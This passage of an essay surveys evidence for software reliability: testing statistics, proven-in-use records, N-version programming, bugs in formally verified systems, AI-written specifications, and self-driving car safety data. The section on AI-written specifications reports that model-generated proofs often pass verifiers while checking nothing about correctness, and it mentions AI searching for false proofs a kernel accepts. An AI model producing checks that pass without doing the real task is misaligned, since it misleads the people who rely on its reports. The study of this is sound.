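Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a slightly different calculation. They allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter, and calculated the average time testers would wait to see the first failure.

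| Copies tested in parallel | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

A shorter test still gives some information about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much. Their calculation needs a prior, and they used one that treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the software survives a further s hours is then

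t / (t + s)

A program that has run for any length of time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After a failure-free year, its chance of failing on the next ten-hour flight is about 1 in 880, while the FAA target allows about 1 in 100 million. A more favourable prior would give a lower chance of failure, but that prior would need its own evidence.

### Fixing bugs and speeding up the tests

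Developers normally test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test again, so the failure rate falls as they work. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to these rates to predict the rate after the latest fix. This could save time, because nobody would have to test the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, their target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it. The last bugs are so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the trend over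 the first few fixes continues far beyond the data.

Since 1993, faster computers have weakened the argument that testing would take too long. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a small control algorithm at the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A single processor core could run the algorithm about a million times per second, or 320 times per second with a second program checking each answer. Three billion flight hours at ten inputs per second contain about 108 trillion inputs. At 320 per second each, 10,000 cores could run and check them all in about a year.

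With enough computing power, a program that small could be run through the required number of tests. But the inputs would have to come from a simulator, so the evidence would depend on the assumption that the simulator matches real flying extremely closely. If one flight hour in 100 million contains a situation that the simulator leaves out, and the software fails in it, the failure rate is ten times the target. Realistic tests are also harder to generate because flight software responds to the history of its inputs as well as the latest one.

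### What a "proven in use" record leaves out

Some developers avoid testing and rely on past operation. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls software with a long enough failure-free history *proven in use*. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that, according to safety assessors, many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a safety level. One client had about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99% confidence takes 46 million such hours, so the record looks more than twice as long as necessary. But it supports this bound on the failure rate only if the four conditions for the 3/n bound hold, and the logs may not show whether they do.

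**The inputs match real use.** Ladkin and Littlewood point out that one trial of an operating system is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including every input and its timing. Almost no such sequence occurs twice. The statistics require past and future sequences to come from the same distribution, which a log of past use cannot show. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new use would have to repeat exactly the recorded sequences, but that is stricter than the statistics require, since a pollster can predict an election without interviewing everyone who votes.

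A small difference between the old setting and the new one can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The developer's log probably won't include that combination, because maintenance doesn't count as normal operation. If the combination sometimes occurs in the new setting, the software will sometimes fail there, despite its perfect record.

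Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the two distributions be identical. A known difference can be acceptable when the claim is modest. If a fraction f of the demands in the new setting is of a kind missing from the record, and the rest follow the old distribution, the failure probability can rise by at most f. An f of 0.0001 is acceptable for a claimed failure probability of 0.001, but a claim of one in a billion would require showing that f is below one in a billion, which is as hard as showing that the failure probability itself is that low.

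The surroundings can also differ in ways that nobody thinks to log. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of failure-free operation in places with good GPS reception would have revealed this assumption.

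**Every failure is noticed.** One fault can hide another. Suppose a sensor breaks and the engineers leave that run out of the statistics because the sensor was to blame. If the control program also mishandled the faulty reading, they have discarded a software failure.

**The trials are independent.** Each run must start with nothing left over from the one before. Ladkin and Littlewood cite Linux, which leaves part of the computer's memory uncleared at start-up because it uses the contents to generate random numbers. A run can therefore depend on the previous one. Some reactor protection systems come much closer to independence because they return to the same initial state after every demand.

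**The software has not changed.** *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the standard, notes that even its lowest safety level requires nearly 500,000 failure-free hours for 99% confidence, all on exactly the same version. An update after 400,000 hours sets the count back to zero unless someone can show that the change makes no difference. According to the chapter, these conditions are so strict that the standard's guidance is "all but inapplicable in most cases for software".

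A user who wanted to make the assumptions explicit would have to keep far more than a count of hours.

| Assumption | What to record |
|---|---|
| The inputs match real use | All inputs with their relative timing, the intended new use, and surrounding conditions such as radio signals |
| Every failure is noticed | How people or programs looked for failures, and how they ruled out failures hidden by other faults |
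| The trials are independent | The state in which each run started, and any run that started in an unusual state |
| The software has not changed | The exact version and hardware behind each logged hour |

Ladkin and Littlewood want this material in the safety case alongside the statistics. An assessor could then question the GPS assumption before anyone relied on it, but only if someone had thought to record radio signals.

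### Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions

If nobody can test one program to 10⁻⁹, engineers might combine several less reliable ones. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The system runs all of them on the same inputs and takes the majority answer, so a bug in one version does no harm if the others are right.

Butler and Finelli show why this looks attractive. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million, a rate that testers can measure. If the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶. There are three pairs, so the majority is wrong about 3 times in a trillion. At one input per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, and nobody has had to test it for nearly that long.

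The multiplication is invalid if the versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli note that a system built from the same three versions could then have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour. Testing the combined system would not establish independence either. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

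The assumption was partly explicit. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote in 1985 that its effectiveness depended on a "fundamental conjecture": separate teams would have a low probability of making errors that coincide. Knight and Leveson point out that "low probability" is too vague to test. The multiplication requires a much more precise condition, which often went unstated, that one version's failure on an input makes another's failure no more likely.

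### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

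Six of the versions never failed, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result far exceeded that threshold.

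The students had often misunderstood the same things. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not always on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and whenever the second version failed, so did the first.

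Voting reduced the average failure rate across possible groups of three versions to about 0.004%, roughly an eighteenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the rate by a factor of more than 600.

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they understood it. Knight and Leveson quote them describing the programming as casual, the programs as small and the acceptance tests as inadequate. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions entered service. The critics also pointed to their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

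Knight and Leveson reply that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They had kept the programmers apart, and versions from universities 3,000 miles from each other failed on the same inputs. They also argue that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. Reports of the six-language experiment lacked the data needed to check independence, and the experiment's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

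The reply is convincing on independence. A better process might well remove more faults, but the advocates needed evidence that the remaining failures were independent, and they had not tested for it. A later NASA study with 20 versions, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), tested for independence and rejected it again. Kelly was one of the co-authors.

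The critics have a stronger point about scale and experience. The programs were short and written by students, although one programmer with more than ten years' experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as a beginner's. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the program they studied and do not claim that N-version programming is useless. Butler and Finelli add that no such experiment could justify assuming independence at extreme reliability. If the versions are poor enough to fail together during a feasible test, testers learn little about much better versions, and if they are so good that no joint failures appear, testers learn almost nothing about independence.

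*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in the method is returning because language models have made extra versions cheap. The lower cost is no evidence that the versions fail independently, and versions from the same model may well share its mistakes.

### Modest claims and extreme ones

A test record can still support a modest claim. Ashmore calculates that 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability no higher than one in a million per demand, with 99% confidence. That many tests is practical for many small programs that act only on demand. For software that runs continuously, the same level would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thinks is barely plausible.

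Testers can sometimes try every possible input. Ashmore's example is a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which allow about 134 million combinations. A 32-core computer could test them all within a day. If the program's output depends only on its current input, the test result requires no assumption about how often each input occurs in use. It still depends on correct requirements, a reliable checking program and test hardware that behaves like the real hardware. Ashmore states all these conditions explicitly, along with the need for realistic inputs in ordinary statistical tests.

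A rough figure can also improve decisions. When analysts combine the failure rates of an aircraft's components, some give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹. According to the calculation, all the effort should then go to the mechanical parts. In a simplified example by Ashmore, replacing that figure with a justified rate of 10⁻² shows that the software and its mechanical backup deserve attention first.

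Software can't be tested to 10⁻⁹, but this doesn't show that a model-based guarantee reaches that figure. Butler and Finelli write that experiments can compare N-version programming with formal verification only at low or moderate reliability. At higher reliability, anyone choosing between them has to extrapolate or rely on reasoning that no experiment has confirmed.

Suppose engineers have proved a program correct and have also run it for a year without a failure. Even if the proof's assumptions are false, the test suggests a failure rate of at most about 3 in 10,000 per hour. By the assumption-doubt formula, the probability that the assumptions are false would have to be below about three in a million to bring the overall rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n bound, showing from experience that the probability is that low would take about a million verified programs, none of them with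 a false assumption.

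## Formally verified distributed systems: where the bugs were found

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined the assumptions behind IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system depended on at least one false assumption.

A distributed system of this kind keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service continues when one crashes. The servers follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for passing on changes and keeping the copies consistent. Protocols are hard to program correctly because messages can arrive late or out of order and servers can stop at any moment.

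IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft. Their developers set out to prove *linearizability*, which means that clients get the answers a single server would give if it handled one request at a time. IronFleet's developers also aimed to prove that the system keeps making progress. Chapar's proof concerns a weaker property, *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. For example, a client that reads a reply can also read the question.

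All three guarantees depended on parts that nobody had proved correct: the specifications, which people wrote and trusted; the verification tools, which had to report failures properly; and the *shim layer*, ordinary code between the verified code and the operating system that reads from the network and writes to the disk.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems and found 16. They read the code and specifications, listed the assumptions each system seemed to make, and tested them. They also used a *fuzzer*, a program that disturbs a system's environment, here by duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and returning false error messages. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

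| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### A request that arrives in pieces

Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, an internet protocol that delivers data in order but as a continuous stream. A program that reads from the stream gets whatever has arrived so far, which may be only part of a request. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single read as a complete request. When it received only part of one, it tried to decode the fragment, failed, and crashed the server. The fix is to keep reading until the whole request has arrived.

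This assumption was hidden because it was only implicit in the shim's code, which the proof did not cover. Short requests usually arrive in one piece, so casual testing could easily have missed the problem. Writing the assumption down would probably have exposed it, because an experienced network programmer would immediately reject the claim that "one read returns one request".

### Packets that arrive twice or not at all

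Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues built a test in which client A stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with a request. Client B reads the request and stores a reply. The network then delivers a second copy of A's first packet to another server, which applies it again and overwrites the request. Client C, reading from that server, sees the reply but finds "NA" where the request should be, which violates causal consistency.

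The server did check that every update on which a new one depended had already arrived. An old duplicate passes that check.

If a packet is lost, the receiving server never gets the update and holds back all later updates that depend on it. Its clients may then keep reading old data indefinitely.

Chapar's proof explicitly assumed that packets are not duplicated. Its developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties stated in their formal model hold, and the lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* likewise explain that the protocol was proved correct on the condition that packets are not duplicated. This condition was easy to check, since UDP is well known to allow duplicate packets, but the shim used UDP anyway.

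The lost packet also shows a limit in what Chapar's developers had tried to prove. Their proof did not guarantee that updates would eventually arrive, and old data can still be causally consistent.

### Memory, specifications and tools

One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran out of memory because it listed the missing entries with a function that called itself once for each entry. The function is correct in a mathematical model with unlimited memory. The zero in the table therefore means that the protocols' logic had no known errors, not that verified code never crashed. IronFleet's developers had dealt with a similar limit by proving that every message fits into a single UDP packet.

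The dispute over IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and most applications expect the system to carry it out only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission and that their definition of linearizability did not include this property. They added a comment saying so to the source code, which made the assumption explicit for later users.

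The bugs in the tools were cruder. IronFleet's package included a theorem prover that could not start because its libraries were built for a different type of processor. The verifier printed its usual summary and a separate message that the prover had failed, but the build tool read only the summary and reported that the program had passed. Any program would have passed, even one containing a plainly false statement.

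### What the proofs achieved

A critic can point out that nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. People copy data across servers mainly to keep a service available, and the proofs did not guarantee availability. A user told only that Verdi was "verified" would have expected more than its proof covered.

Fonseca and colleagues went through a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented a kind of error that mature, heavily used software still contains. The unverified systems also had the other kinds of bug, with 17 in communication and 8 in recovery after a crash.

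However, those 12 were only about 2% of the roughly 550 bugs in the sample. Most of the others were in data storage and management tools, which the three verified systems largely lacked. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and were studied by a different method.

Finding no protocol bugs in three systems is also weak statistical evidence that verified systems lack them. If the three were a random sample of verified systems, the exact form of the 3/n bound would still allow 63% of such systems to contain a protocol bug that this kind of search would find. The proofs are a better reason for confidence. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate its proven properties only if the programmers make a mistake and the specification or verifier has a gap that misses that particular mistake. N-version programming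 relied on the same hope that mistakes would not coincide, and verification fails in the same way if the people who write the program and the specification share a misunderstanding. Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the specification's writer create its tests.

Defenders can also argue that the proofs narrowed down where testers had to look. The bugs were in parts of the systems that were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the code that the guarantees relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that tests only the unverified parts and concentrates on their connections with verified code. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but missed the memory crash, a test condition in Chapar that could never fail, and a verifier that reported success after a user had interrupted it.

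The figure of 13 out of 16 is weak evidence of how PK would do on a new system, because its designers built it after finding these bugs. The bugs were concentrated in the connecting code partly because the search left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. The three systems studied were research prototypes that had not gone through years of commercial use.

### Verified software since then

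More recent cases mostly fit the pattern. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file-compression program, in the language Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then ran the program about 105 million times on varied inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that supports every Lean program. It also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had no proofs.

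*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. In February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of libcrux's developers, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's list of four appears in a later revision of the paper.

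*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) also reports a longer record for HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified code that adapts the library to different machines. Bhargavan admits introducing one of libcrux's bugs, in a fallback. The evidence for that part of the library came from tests, which missed the bug because they ran on newer machines that never used the fallback.

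The core of a verifier can also be wrong. Lean relies on a *kernel*, a small program that checks every step of a proof. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Six days later, a second notice from Lean (2026) reported another bug with the same effect. Triggering either bug required a program written to get a false proof past the kernel, so the bugs cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith. They matter more if an AI system searches for anything the kernel will accept.

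A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the second bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that one false proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

### seL4's published assumptions

*What the Proofs Assume*, from the developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, lists what their proofs take for granted. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware all work correctly. The document also warns that devices able to write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need verification too.

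A list of assumptions like this can get shorter. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, was correct. On some processors, the team can now check the compiler's output against the source code, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler.

One assumption on the list is known to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel that could carry information, and the page says, "We know this not to be the case." The main channel missing from the model is timing. When two programs share a processor's fast memory, one can time its own operations and infer what the other has been doing. The proof still holds for the channels in the model, but it does not cover timing leaks. For anyone who needs protection against them, x in the assumption-doubt formula is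 100%, and the bound on the total risk is q. The proofs that seL4 behaves as specified and that programs cannot tamper with each other's data do not depend on this assumption.

According to the page, even the list may be incomplete in one area. The developers had to work out by hand which conditions to prove about the kernel's own memory use, and readers have to trust that they found them all.

Lean can print the assumptions behind a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code that allowed a few lines to "prove" the theorem. Lean marked the proof as correct, but the printed list of assumptions contained an extra item showing that the proof relied on the compiler, which gave anyone who read the list a reason to be suspicious.

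### Neural networks and rounded numbers

Some verifiers try to prove that no small change to an image can alter how a neural network classifies it. They usually treat the network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. The rounding errors can add up over millions of operations, and they differ between processors and software libraries.

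Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. For some images, a verifier had proved that no change up to a given size would alter the network's answer, but they found changes within that size that did alter it when the network ran. The assumption of exact arithmetic was usually hidden, because earlier research on neural-network verification had rarely discussed rounding.

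Jia and Rinard's result shows that such a guarantee cannot be relied on against an attacker. It doesn't show how often rounding causes mistakes in ordinary use, because they searched for cases where the network was close to the boundary between two answers. They recommend that verifiers model the rounding exactly or allow for the worst case. Another option is networks that calculate with whole numbers.

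### When AI writes the specification

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why the share of programs that pass a verifier can mislead. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a verifier will accept the proof.

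Researchers repeated an earlier method for producing verified programs, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no condition that the result had to meet, so the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification. The examples in the prompt also lacked such conditions, so these figures probably reflect the method more than the model's ability.

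Vempaty and colleagues' method requires a reference to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (about 11%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (about 15%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but some failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into the final programming language.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 500 real problems in open-source software. It compares how often Claude Opus 4.8 solved them under different conditions. The rates here are averages over three verification tools.

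| What the model had | Problems solved, according to hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem description only | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with a specification the model wrote itself | 84.8% |
| The location of the code to change, without a specification | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The specifications caused more difficulty than the proofs. When Ma and colleagues also required the program to pass verification against the model's own specification, the success rate changed by less than two percentage points. But in a separate test, only 56% of specifications passed an audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out part of what the problem required. In 13.1%, it ruled out correct behaviour.

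The tests had gaps as well. When auditors looked for inputs on which the unaided model's solutions differed from the official fix, the share of problems solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The auditors were also AI models, so both audits are fallible. Neither study measured how often people make mistakes in comparable specifications, so the results show where the errors in AI-written proofs are, but not that AI makes more of them than human experts do.

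Some evidence also suggests that AI models copy errors from the program into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs that contained mistakes, and only about a quarter of these programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirement. In the less common cases where a faulty program passed verification, the specification more often repeated the program's mistake than was merely too weak.

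This defeats the double protection Fonseca and colleagues described, because an error in the program produces a matching error in the specification. If a model wrote the specification without seeing the program, it couldn't copy the program's errors directly, but the errors in the two might still not be independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed this for separately written programs.

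## Self-driving cars: a formal driving rule and the mileage record

Both kinds of evidence exist for self-driving cars. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has published a driving rule with a mathematical proof. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes mileage and crash data for its driverless fleet.

### The safe gap behind another car

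A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it, so no developer can promise that it will never be in an accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aim for a car that never causes one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as formulas. It has rules for cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility, but the simplest rule concerns the distance to the car in front.

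Suppose the leader, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes. The follower, travelling at speed v, takes r seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It covers vr + ½ar² and reaches a speed of v + ar. It then brakes at a rate of at least b and needs at most another (v + ar)²/2b to stop. The leader brakes at a rate of at most m, so it covers at least u²/2m before stopping. The safe gap is the follower's distance minus the leader's:

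gap = vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/2b − u²/2m

For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 m/s², the follower's braking at least 4 m/s² and the leader's at most 8 m/s². The gap is then 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the follower must respond as just described until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the leader, as long as the limits hold and the leader does not reverse.

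| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The response takes 0.6 seconds | 84 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The follower can brake at only 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| The leader can stop instantly | 135 m |

If the road is wet and the following car can brake at only 3 m/s², a gap of 79 metres no longer guarantees that it will avoid a collision. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 56 km/h. The braking limit is an explicit assumption, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow. To use them, the car needs to detect that the road is slippery.

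The proof also requires the follower's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the leader's assumed maximum, a condition that the formal statement of the result omits. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², and the leader, at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe gap of 21 metres. The cars' calculated stopping positions don't overlap, but the cars would collide after about 2.4 seconds, while both are still moving. Engineers normally assume that the leader can brake hard, so the condition holds for sensible settings, but someone who used only the formula could miss it.

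A proof checker would reject that step without the condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that, within the model, the RSS rules for distance along the road prevent collisions. Its method also generates monitors that compare the model with a driving simulation and report where the two differ.

### Errors in what the car perceives

The formula takes the gap and both speeds as given. If the car's sensors miss the leader altogether, the software has no gap to check, so it won't brake for the leader. If the software estimates the leader's speed at 30 m/s when it is really 25, it will calculate a safe gap of 79 metres when the car needs 96.

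Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem. They want at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect every object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then support a target of one fatality per billion hours. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, and the errors are independent, both err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, testing one subsystem to the one-in-32,000 level takes about 95,000 hours.

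The same multiplication failed for Knight and Leveson's student programs. Cameras and radar use different physics, which is a better reason to expect independent failures than having programmers work separately, but a cluttered scene or an unusual object could still confuse both. Directly measuring how often both fail together would take billions of hours, which the method was meant to avoid.

The RSS proof also assumes that the computers, brakes and other hardware work. Separate standards deal with those faults.

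### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Assuming harder braking by the leader is safer but makes the car keep further back. If the car had to allow for every leader stopping instantly, it would keep 135 metres back, and other drivers would fill the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the limits, because they determine what one driver is entitled to assume about another.

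The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers of safety models must consider. To explain the term, IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a driver passing a pedestrian beside the road. The driver knows that the pedestrian could jump into the road at any moment, but normally doesn't drive as if that were about to happen.

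A car travelling at 10 m/s that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 17.5 metres to stop. A car that had to allow for every pedestrian stepping out without warning would have to drive very slowly along any busy street, but one that allows for none will eventually hit a child. Engineers can measure how often people step out, but the acceptable frequency depends partly on what society expects from drivers.

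A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check the results. IEEE's working group warns that following this practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE approved an amendment to the original standard in 2025.

Data can help to set a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake, but the limit then depends on an estimate of how often rare, extreme stops occur. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one emergency stop in a million exceeds 8 m/s², engineers would need about three million recorded stops, with none above that figure. Those stops would also have to be representative of the roads where the car will drive. Records of braking alone would miss cases where the vehicle ahead hits a stationary lorry, which can stop it far more abruptly than any brakes could.

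### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that mileage alone cannot validate a self-driving car. Verifying their target of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and they say testing would have to start again if a single line of code changed. They also argue that simulation does not solve this, because a simulator that predicts accidents well for one version of the software may not do so for the next. The new version might make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not reproduce.

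The RSS paper gives a figure of 30 million miles for a car merely as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculate about nine times as many, because they use a lower death rate and because they require 95% confidence. Their rate is the American one for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about a third of the rate that the RSS paper assumes. At 95% confidence, the 3/n bound then gives about 275 million miles, all without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car with some fatalities is 20% safer than human drivers takes many more miles, about 5 billion for an even chance of a significant result and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would show a rate no worse than the 77 reported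 injuries per 100 million miles among human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock list several reasons why even these distances are optimistic. The software will change during the test, nobody knows exactly how many human crashes go unreported, and human driving is getting safer. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In an email discussion of the figures among safety engineers, Thomas (2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*) added that the test miles must include the same conditions as the human miles, and equally often.

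### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. About 92 million of them were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

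| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. But Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo had none, the evidence that its death rate is lower would fall just short of 95% confidence.

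The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes (88 instead of 169). The RSS following rule addresses front-to-rear crashes, but the count includes cases where another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, which no rule about the Waymo's own following distance could prevent.

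The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. The crash record includes this failure, which a proof about driving decisions would not have covered.

### What the comparison assumes

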